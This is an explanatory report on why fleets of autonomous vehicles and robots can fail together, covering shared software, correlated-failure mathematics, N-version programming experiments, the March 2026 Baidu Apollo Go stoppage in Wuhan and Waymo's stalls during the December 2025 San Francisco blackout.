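# Fleet-wide failure and remote hijacking of autonomous vehicles and robots

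## Why many vehicles or robots can fail together

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that can drive itself for all or part of a trip. Companies usually run these vehicles in fleets, and have begun to do the same with robots. Here, a fleet is all the vehicles or robots that run one maker's or operator's software and depend on its servers. A city's robotaxis form a fleet, and so do private cars that get their software from the same carmaker, whoever owns them.

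When a fleet shares software, engineers can correct a mistake once for every machine, but one fault can also stop or misdirect many machines at once. Shared software also makes the fleet a larger target for intruders. Remote compromise is unauthorised access to a vehicle, a robot or its servers over a network. Its severity depends largely on whether the intruder reaches the driving controls (steering, braking and propulsion) or only such things as locks, lights, location data and engine start.

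Whether the harm from a fleet of specialised AI systems stays local and contained depends on how much the machines have in common. People often assume that a system that only drives or packs boxes can do only local harm, and for a single machine that is hard to dispute.

### What one fleet shares

Vehicles in a fleet normally run copies of the same driving policy, the trained software that turns sensor readings into movements. The equivalent for robots is the robot policy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Alphabet's robotaxi company produces its driving policy. Engineers train one large model and adapt it into three "teacher" models: one that drives, one that simulates traffic, and a critic that grades driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and installs the student driver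 in its vehicles. Waymo uses the simulator and the critic to find the driver's mistakes, but all three derive from the same large model, so a blind spot in that model could in principle pass into all of them.

Waymo partly addresses the risk of many cars failing together by giving each car a separate validation layer, which, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also says there that it moved from many small modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few large models because the modules became impossible to maintain at scale. Using fewer models leaves fewer places where a fault can go unnoticed, but a fault in any one model affects more of the driving.

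Waymo's cars also share detailed maps, which an AI-driven system updates continuously. The driving policy uses the map as an input alongside the sensors, so a wrong entry won't necessarily cause a wrong turn, but every car that uses that street will have the same wrong entry.

New software arrives wirelessly, as an over-the-air update. A careful maker uses a staged rollout, sending the update to a small group first and widening the group only if no fault appears. The update comes from the backend, the maker's or operator's servers, which exchange data and commands with the fleet. Some robots depend on the backend for every movement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 robots packed phones and did other manual tasks using a robot policy that ran on cloud computers. The robots sent camera images over a dedicated link and got back short sequences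 of movements. Their pooled experience was then used to improve the policy for the whole group.

Driverless vehicles also share remote assistance staff, who answer a vehicle's requests or confirm its plans, usually without steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That is enough staff when few vehicles need help at the same time, but if several hundred sent requests together, most would have to wait.

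Designers decide what a waiting vehicle does. They aim for a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that a truck should stay safe if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. It added that neither its staff nor outsiders can steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its staff can only suggest or approve driving choices, and that the onboard software can reject their suggestions. Markey's office found that every company it asked claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but it pointed to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle that casts doubt on this claim. A stop that is safe for one vehicle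 may also be unsafe when a hundred vehicles stop on the same street at once.

Beneath all this lie services that the operator does not run, such as mobile networks, satellite positioning and mains electricity.

### The argument that the risk is local

Treating the risk as local depends on three assumptions. The first is that one machine can do only as much harm as its mass, speed and location allow. The second is that machines fail independently, so a failure in one is no reason to expect failures in the rest. The third is that people notice and correct faults before the harm adds up.

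The argument matters for AI regulation because some rules apply to models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for any model, so it would have covered a driving model of that size. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, but only for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A driving or robot model trained with as much compute may be too specialised to qualify.

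It is easier to find rules of this kind that seem to assume the local-risk argument than a named person who defends it. Even the legislators may not have assumed it, since they also had reason to leave cars out because vehicle law already covered them. Specialised and general systems also overlap. Waymo used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to train the part of its own model that interprets rare and complex scenes.

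The strongest premise is that a machine's mass and speed limit the harm it can do. A two-tonne car can kill its passengers and people nearby, but not people across town. The total harm from a fleet still depends on how many machines go wrong in the same period.

People who assess safety commonly assume that failures are independent. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) assume that each mile an autonomous vehicle drives carries the same small chance of a crash, whatever happened in the others. They concede that this may not really hold and defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical settings. It probably is acceptable for estimating an average crash rate. However, correlation between vehicles' failures does not change the average, so even a perfect estimate of it would not reveal the risk of hundreds of vehicles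 failing on the same day.

Waymo describes a correction loop in which a critic flags poor driving, the company generates better behaviour as training data, and a simulator tests the result. Waymo says it releases the improved driver once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. This loop suits faults that appear occasionally over millions of miles, but it can't stop a fault that hits the whole fleet within a minute. Each correction also changes the driver that the old safety record described, which is why Zhao and colleagues allow for a new failure rate after any major update.

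In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model large numbers of AI agents that act on a common foundation model. They prove that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the probability of an irreversible disaster. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review never intercepts the irreversible act in time, and the agents are not vehicles. Still, the distinction between reversible and irreversible failures is useful for robotaxis. Fast detection helps a lot with stoppages, because a stopped robotaxi can start again, but it helps much less with crashes.

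### What a little correlation does

Correlated failures are failures of several units that are likelier to occur together than chance would make them. The effect on a fleet is easy to calculate. Let each of N units fail in a given hour with probability p, and let r be the correlation between the failures of any two units: 0 if one failure has no bearing on the other, 1 if the two always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever r may be. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

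Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The first part of the variance, Np(1 − p), is the variance of N independent units. The rest comes from pairs of units. Each unit has N − 1 partners, and each pairing adds r times the variance of a single unit. A large fleet has so many pairs that even a tiny r can make their contribution larger than the first part.

A large robotaxi fleet has about 4,000 units. If each has a 0.0001 probability of failing in a given hour, the fleet averages 0.4 failures an hour. When failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.63. When the correlation between any two units' failures is 0.01, which is too small to notice by watching two cars, the standard deviation is about 4.05.

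Adding units to a fleet does not reduce the relative spread in failures when those failures are correlated. If units fail independently, a fleet a hundred times larger has a spread ten times smaller in proportion to its mean. At r = 0.01, the spread stays at about ten times the mean, however many units the operator adds. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for their AI agents, showing that the shared model sets a minimum for worst-case losses that adding agents cannot lower. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result shows that this minimum exists but not how high it would be in practice.

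Reliability engineers often describe the same thing with the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a common cause, meaning a single event or fault that makes many units fail. In the simplest version, the event stops every unit. If 1% of each unit's failures come from such an event, it happens with probability 0.000001 per hour, or about once in 114 years of continuous operation. At 10%, it happens about once in 11 years.

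| Share of failures from a fleet-wide event | Standard deviation of failures per hour | Average time between fleet-wide events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | none occur |
| 0.1% | 1.41 | 1,140 years |
| 1% | 4.05 | 114 years |
| 10% | 12.7 | 11 years |

*For 4,000 units, each with a failure probability of 0.0001 per hour. The shares are illustrations, not estimates for any real fleet.*

The 1% row has the same standard deviation, 4.05, as r = 0.01 above, because the beta factor and the correlation are almost equal when the common event stops every unit. Hardly any hour in that fleet has four failures. Nearly all the variance comes from one hour in a million, in which 4,000 units stop. A quite different fleet, in which some event stops a random tenth of the vehicles about every 14 months, has the same correlation of 0.01. A city planning for stalled robotaxis would want to know which kind of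 fleet it had, and it could not tell from r alone.

If vehicles failed independently, the probability of 100 failing in the same hour would be near 10^−198. More than 100 robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan in March 2026, which alone rules out independent failures in that fleet.

None of this requires most faults to be shared, and the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is good evidence that most are not. Over a working day, its engineers logged 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. In the worst shared fault they describe, a computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes of each other, and none of the four came back before the run ended. All 96 robots stopped together only for the operators' lunch hour. Faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's operating time, and after a typical fault the other robots kept working at almost the same rate, partly because the recovery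 system restarts only the part that failed. But a one-day run is too short to reveal an event that happens once in 11 years, or even once a year, so an operator with an excellent record of contained faults may still not know its beta factor.

### Defects, services and access

Common causes come in kinds that behave differently, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

A shared latent defect is a fault present in every copy of the software that shows only when a unit meets the triggering situation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, discuss why failures cluster in a single system. Some inputs make the software fail, and the surroundings can keep producing those inputs for a while. A sudden change in driving conditions, for example, may lead one vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. In a fleet running identical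 software, every vehicle is vulnerable to the same inputs, so whether they fail together depends on whether they meet those inputs at the same time. An oddly shaped trailer affects vehicles one at a time, perhaps months apart and in different cities, but a flood or a dust storm may affect every vehicle in town at once. When failures are spread out, the maker has time to act between them, often through a recall, a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect that the maker must remedy. For many recalls, the remedy is now a software update.

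A shared trigger or service can make many machines fail at the same time. When a backend, a mobile network or a city's electricity fails, every unit that relies on it loses it at once, including units whose own software has no defect. A faulty update is also a shared trigger. It introduces a defect, but the update schedule determines when machines fail, so if a maker sends the update to every machine overnight, they will all fail by morning. The useful defences are staged rollouts, backup connections and vehicles that can reach a minimal risk condition without outside help.

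An attacker's shared access is harder to fit into the formula. The same password, key or server flaw may open many machines, and a person picks the moment and the targets. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a bad update is a common shock that arrives at random, whereas in an attack the attacker chooses every quantity that chance would have set. They add that a larger fleet attracts more effort from attackers when the prize grows with the size of the fleet and the cost of the attack does not. A failure rate from past operation is a poor guide to attacks, because an intruder who could stop the whole fleet on a quiet Sunday can wait for the evening rush.

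### Different software as a safeguard

One way to keep identical copies from failing together is to make them differ. Software engineers tried a form of this long before robotaxis with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, three programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would produce a wrong majority about three times in a million.

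*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that condition. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that determines from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, all 27 ran on a million more. The experimenters counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference version.

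Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes without copying each other, apparently because the hard parts of a problem are hard for everybody. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers have limited precision.

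Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Its proponents still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

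*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) has since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents built on 23 models, which worked from the original specification in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model, vendor or language did not eliminate the mistake. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419.

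For a fleet, the relevant comparison is between 27 different programs and 27 copies of one program, which would all fail on any input that defeated it. In the 1986 experiment, no input defeated more than eight of the 27 programs. Dividing a fleet between two separately developed driving policies would thus probably reduce the number of vehicles that a single defect can affect, though by less than if the policies failed independently, and at roughly double the development cost.

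Diversity inside each vehicle has similar limits. Waymo combines cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar partly because each can detect what another misses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that using different sensor principles can often reduce, but cannot entirely eliminate, the common factors behind poor performance. A separate validation layer helps to the extent that its designers made different assumptions from the people who built the automated driver.

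A city can't count on rival companies to supply the variety either. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes an industry moving towards the same design. The British company Wayve trained a single model for the entire driving task, and Tesla replaced its separate, hand-written components with a system that learns the task end to end. Given the results of the coding experiments, it would be rash to assume that similar designs have different defects, although they may.

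Using different driving policies in each half of a fleet also doesn't protect against the failure of a mobile network that both halves use, or a stolen password that gives access to both. To limit these risks, an operator needs compartmentalisation in a wider sense, which means dividing the fleet so that one fault or intrusion reaches only part of it. Each part has separate servers, credentials and update schedules, but all the vehicles can run the same software.

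## Wuhan, March 2026: more than 100 robotaxis stop at once

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Its largest fleet in China is in Wuhan and has more than 1,000 driverless cars, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of those cars stopped in traffic at about the same time and stayed there. Neither Baidu nor the authorities had published a cause by early September, so any explanation is partly inference.

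### The evening of 31 March

A passenger surnamed Zhou got into an Apollo Go car at about 8.30 pm. She told City News Service, for *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, that the car kept warning her of a problem and advising her not to open the door, and that it stopped on an elevated road after more than ten minutes. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The technology news site TechNode describes cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane, with their hazard lights flashing.

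Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, with trucks passing on both sides. The doors worked, but he thought it safer to stay inside, he told Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His calls from the rear-seat screen cut off automatically. He eventually reached a hotline, and the company promised to send a specialist. When nobody had come after almost an hour, he called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm.

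The SOS buttons worked at least some of the time. TechNode reports failed buttons and busy hotlines, which matches Lu's first attempts. But another passenger told Red Star News, in an interview quoted in 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), that pressing the button connected them to customer service in under 20 seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away. Lu also told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. The problem looks more like an overloaded call centre than broken buttons, although the outage itself may have cut off some calls.

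Other drivers ran into several of the stationary cars from behind. *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (Smy, 2026) cites a count of at least three road accidents. Police reported no injuries, which was probably partly luck, given where some of the cars had stopped. Officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, and by the early hours of 1 April they had got everyone out.

### How many cars, and for how long

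The police notice mentions only "multiple" vehicles. A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news portal's review after a hundred days, puts the number at 80 to 100, while Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* reports "hundreds". The officer's figure is the best of these because it comes from the force that was clearing the roads, but it is a minimum, so the actual number could be much larger.

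If the figure is roughly right, about a tenth of the Wuhan fleet stopped, yet losing the backend for the whole fleet should have stopped every car on the road. Many cars may have been parked or charging that evening, or the officer may have counted only the cars that caused trouble. The fault may also have reached only one part of Baidu's system, with some compartmentalisation, deliberate or not, sparing the rest of the city. Baidu hasn't released the number of cars in service at 8.45 pm, which would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

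Accounts of when service resumed conflict more sharply. Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had already resumed, and EVMagz reported that service was back to normal. But 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that customer service also confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders anywhere in the city. Later events bear out the suspension, so any return to service right after the outage can have lasted only hours.

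Residents began filming Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets again in early July, some with safety drivers inside, but on 9 July most of the fleet was still under covers in remote car parks. Passengers could book rides again from about 3 August, in three districts away from the centre. The outage had lasted a few hours and led to about four months without a public service. Later in August, riders in the city's economic development zone got cars without trouble, while people in Caidian district ordered rides but got no car.

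### What stopped the cars

Police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", which could mean a failed server, a bad update or a fault in the driving policy. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by July, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. In September, 金融科技日报 reported that Baidu still had not explained the fault or what it had changed.

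The company's statements came through its cars and call centre. One passenger's screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive within five minutes. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice message gave the cause as a "network issue". A customer service agent told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction. On 18 August, Apollo Go added a risk notice to its booking app. The notice lists network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks, and ordering a ride counts as accepting them.

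According to 凤凰网's hundred-day review, which names no source for this, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a "minimal risk strategy" that made each car stop where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, similarly told Wang that when many cars stop at once, a breakdown in communication with the backend is more likely than a failure of the driving software.

Zhu's argument is good but not conclusive. A faulty update or a wrong command from the backend could also stop many cars at once, and analysts TechNode consulted thought a flaw in the algorithms was possible. Lu's account slightly supports the lost-contact explanation, because a car that moves off the carriageway once somebody answers can evidently still drive. Passengers were also phoning the police and posting videos from inside the cars, so a general failure of the mobile network seems unlikely.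 The problem was probably in Baidu's own servers or the link to them. The police and company statements don't mention an attack, but outsiders can't rule one out without a published cause.

There was a precedent in San Francisco on 28 June 2022, when nearly 60 driverless cars belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, lost contact with the company's servers, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, an article based on reporting by Wired. Cruise had at least four such outages in roughly two months, and each left cars unable to move for a substantial time. Cruise had built a fleet that stopped when it lost contact with its servers, and this weakness was public knowledge almost four years before Wuhan, though Baidu's cars may have stopped for a different reason. The Cruise outages also suggest that such events can be far more frequent than in any of the illustrative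 fleets in the table above.

### How a safe stop becomes a traffic jam

Baidu hasn't published its rules for a lost connection, but the lost-contact explanation implies that its cars are designed to stop when messages from the backend stop arriving. The car's software can't immediately distinguish a short gap in coverage from a dead server, and the car has also lost remote assistance. It would therefore brake, switch on its hazard lights and wait for the connection to return or for a person to arrive.

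If the sequence above is correct, the stop was the emergency protocol and each car did what its designers intended, although The Next Web reported that the cars "did not activate an emergency protocol". Industry insiders also told The Paper that the stop was a proactive safety measure, and that such measures are not unusual in the industry.

This is a defensible choice for a single car. The car blocks one lane, an agent talks to the passenger, and a recovery crew is free to come. But this response depends on the rest of the fleet working normally. When a hundred cars stop, the fault that stopped them also removes the quickest way to restart them, and a hundred passengers phone a call centre that has enough staff for only a few.

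Recovery crews run short in the same way. Suppose an operator has 20 crews, each of which needs half an hour to clear a car. If 100 cars stall on 100 different days, each blocks the road for half an hour, for a total of 50 car-hours. If all 100 stall together, the crews clear 20 every half-hour, so the last cars wait two and a half hours and the total rises to 150 car-hours. These numbers are invented, and no source reports how many crews Apollo Go had. The real total would be higher, since the crews would have to drive through the jam, and two cars stopped side by side can close a road that one would only narrow.

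This is why a safety assessment of one car can approve a behaviour that is bad for the fleet. The assessor may judge stopping in a lane safer than driving on without support, without considering the risk of many other cars stopping at the same time. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless technology may be safer than human drivers on average but could "still go wrong in completely new ways".

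### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

Stopping in the lane is the best response when a car has lost its sensors or its driving policy, because it needs little more than working brakes and changing lanes would be more dangerous. A car that has only lost its connection still has its sensors and driving policy, so it can still drive. Stopping it in a fast lane needlessly exposes the passenger and the drivers behind to the risk of a serious collision.

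Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's definitions to reflect this, and writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has spent four years trying to set a minimum requirement for what counts as a "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 4, a car must handle its own failures without relying on a human driver. Smith argues that a car waiting for remote help still qualifies if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. But if any standstill counts as a minimal risk condition, designers have no real requirement to meet. His examples of the problem are the robotaxis that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

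Pulling over is harder for the car than stopping in its lane. It has to find a suitable place and cross moving traffic to reach it, without outside advice. An elevated ring road may have no shoulder for long stretches, and where there is one, ambulances may need it. A large fleet looking for kerb space at the same time would also soon fill the good spots. Even so, a hundred cars would block far fewer people on the verge than in the lanes.

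The car could also finish its trip on its onboard software if it had the route, a recent map and the ability to handle whatever it met. This would be a large advantage for a fleet because the cars would no longer all stop together. Some would still get stuck, but in different places and at different times, so crews could deal with them one by one.

The danger is that an operator cut off from its cars cannot see a passenger in trouble, warn the cars about a flooded road or order them to stop. If an intrusion or a bad update caused the connection to fail, a fleet that keeps driving could do much more harm than one that stands still. A car cannot determine the cause from the lost connection alone.

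A sensible compromise is to let a disconnected car drive for a limited time to the nearest place where it can stop out of the way. This gives up some of the benefit of finishing the trip but limits how long the car drives unsupervised. A car would stop in its lane only if it couldn't drive safely.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) proposes rethinking minimal risk conditions around interaction between people and the vehicle. In Wuhan, that might have allowed a police officer to direct a stalled car to the roadside without waiting for Baidu. The designer would then have to make sure that the car obeyed police officers but not pranksters, even when the backend was unavailable.

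### The permit freeze and the new standard

In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). The freeze also held back Baidu's competitors, including Pony.ai and WeRide, though they could keep running the cars they already had. Freezing the whole industry made sense if regulators suspected that other fleets would react the same way to a lost connection.

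The industry-wide review ended in late June, and the authorities then gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. One of the first new permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

Meanwhile the ministry was finishing China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. Work on it began in 2025, so the Wuhan stoppage did not prompt it. The authorities approved the standard on 30 July 2026, and the ministry announced it on 4 August in a notice that appears in 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles. At Level 3, a human driver must take over when the system signals.

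The June draft directly addressed the problem exposed in Wuhan. The ministry published it on 17 June and allowed one week for comments, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). 凤凰网's hundred-day review reports that when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft required the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard system instead of relying on remote staff. On its own, the word "reasonable" is vague enough that Baidu could have argued that stopping in the lane met the requirement.

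TechNode reports that the final standard also covers remote assistance. But two English-language summaries, SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* and the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), don't mention the clause on failed communications, so the June wording may have been changed or removed.

The standard is clearer about where the car should stop. Sun Hang, who helped draft it, told 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 3 car carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. A Level 4 car should aim for a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which Sun called the higher requirement. A robotaxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road misses that aim. But an aim leaves room for exceptions, and much will depend on how testers treat a road with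 nowhere to pull over.

The standard judges vehicles mostly one at a time. A system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and SESEC describes an approval process that includes a review of the manufacturer, an audit of its safety documents, and tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. None of the published summaries mentions a limit on how many cars one server failure may stop. That omission matters less if the tests include a lost connection and require the car to get out of the way without help, because a hundred such cars would do the same. If the tests leave that case out, every car in a fleet could pass and a server failure could still cause the fleet to block roads across a city.

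Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require the operator to send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. This is easy to arrange for one car, but a hundred cars spread across a city would require nearly a hundred people already on the road, since few of them could reach two cars in that time. The rules also require one remote safety officer for each car by default, or one for every three with approval, but these officers cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

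A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators first considered on 25 August 2026, would let the authorities order a manufacturer to suspend or recall an automated driving system that poses a road safety risk. Such an order would apply to every car that uses the system, including cars that had never stopped in traffic.

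## San Francisco, December 2025: a power cut stalls Waymo's robotaxis

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and by the evening Waymo's robotaxis were stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The cars could still drive and request help, but too many requested it at once, whereas Baidu's cars in Wuhan probably stopped because they lost access to their backend.

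### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

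Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Some signals were out by noon, but Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm it began sending cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. The requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day.

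Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some cars evidently stopping more than once, and over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both counted these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as yielding behind another stationary vehicle.

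The count also leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for an hour counts the same as one that waited two minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

### How the queue grew

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stall was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis needing assistance at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. A single car at a junction where the traffic lights were out would have got help promptly and driven on. The blackout put hundreds of cars in that situation, and they all relied on an assistance service that Waymo had sized for ordinary days.

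Such a service can fall behind quickly. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 900 cars share 30 assistants and each request takes one minute, so the assistants can answer 30 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends 0.4 requests an hour, so the fleet sends six a minute, which uses 20% of capacity. In a blackout each car sends four an hour, so the fleet sends 60 a minute, twice what the assistants can answer. After ten minutes 300 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait ten minutes.

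This overstates the backlog somewhat, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next junction and so sends no new requests. With that correction, about 220 cars are standing still after ten minutes, and the number levels off at 450, half the fleet. The other 450 cars then send 30 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can answer, and the average car waits 15 minutes for every 15 minutes it drives.

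The assistants in this example can keep up until each car sends two requests an hour, five times the ordinary rate. Passengers would hardly notice a problem below that rate, but just above it the queue starts to grow. This may be why Waymo's service ran smoothly that afternoon until about five o'clock.

The numbers have to be invented because all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their cars need help (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). But Waymo gave a figure of about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026, which makes the December backlog rather puzzling. Even if all 1,593 long stops had begun within one hour, they would have come at about 27 a minute. Seventy people could have handled that at one minute per request, though they were also serving other cities. Perhaps fewer were on duty in December, or there were many more requests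 than long stops, or each request took several minutes.

Smith also suggests, in what he labels as speculation, that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have added to the delays. He has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for this, which can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is further down the queue. Waymo later told the city that it had introduced a form of triage, which suggests that the order in which requests were answered was part of the problem.

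Researchers had described the staffing problem years earlier. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, to estimate how many remote operators a national fleet would need. If each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts are enough. If an emergency made vehicles need help simultaneously, the same operators would face 147,000 requests. Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently, so its estimates are badly wrong for a blackout, although they are sensible for normal days. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) drops that assumption and works out staffing for requests that arrive in large batches.

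### Ambulances, fire engines and a hotline on hold

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the blackout to get cars moved. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

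Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that delayed its answers to the cars. The hotline was the city's backup for dealing with stuck cars, so one cause made both the main route and the backup fail. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo complied. Its roadside staff and tow trucks collected 62 cars, by its count, and first responders moved two more by hand.

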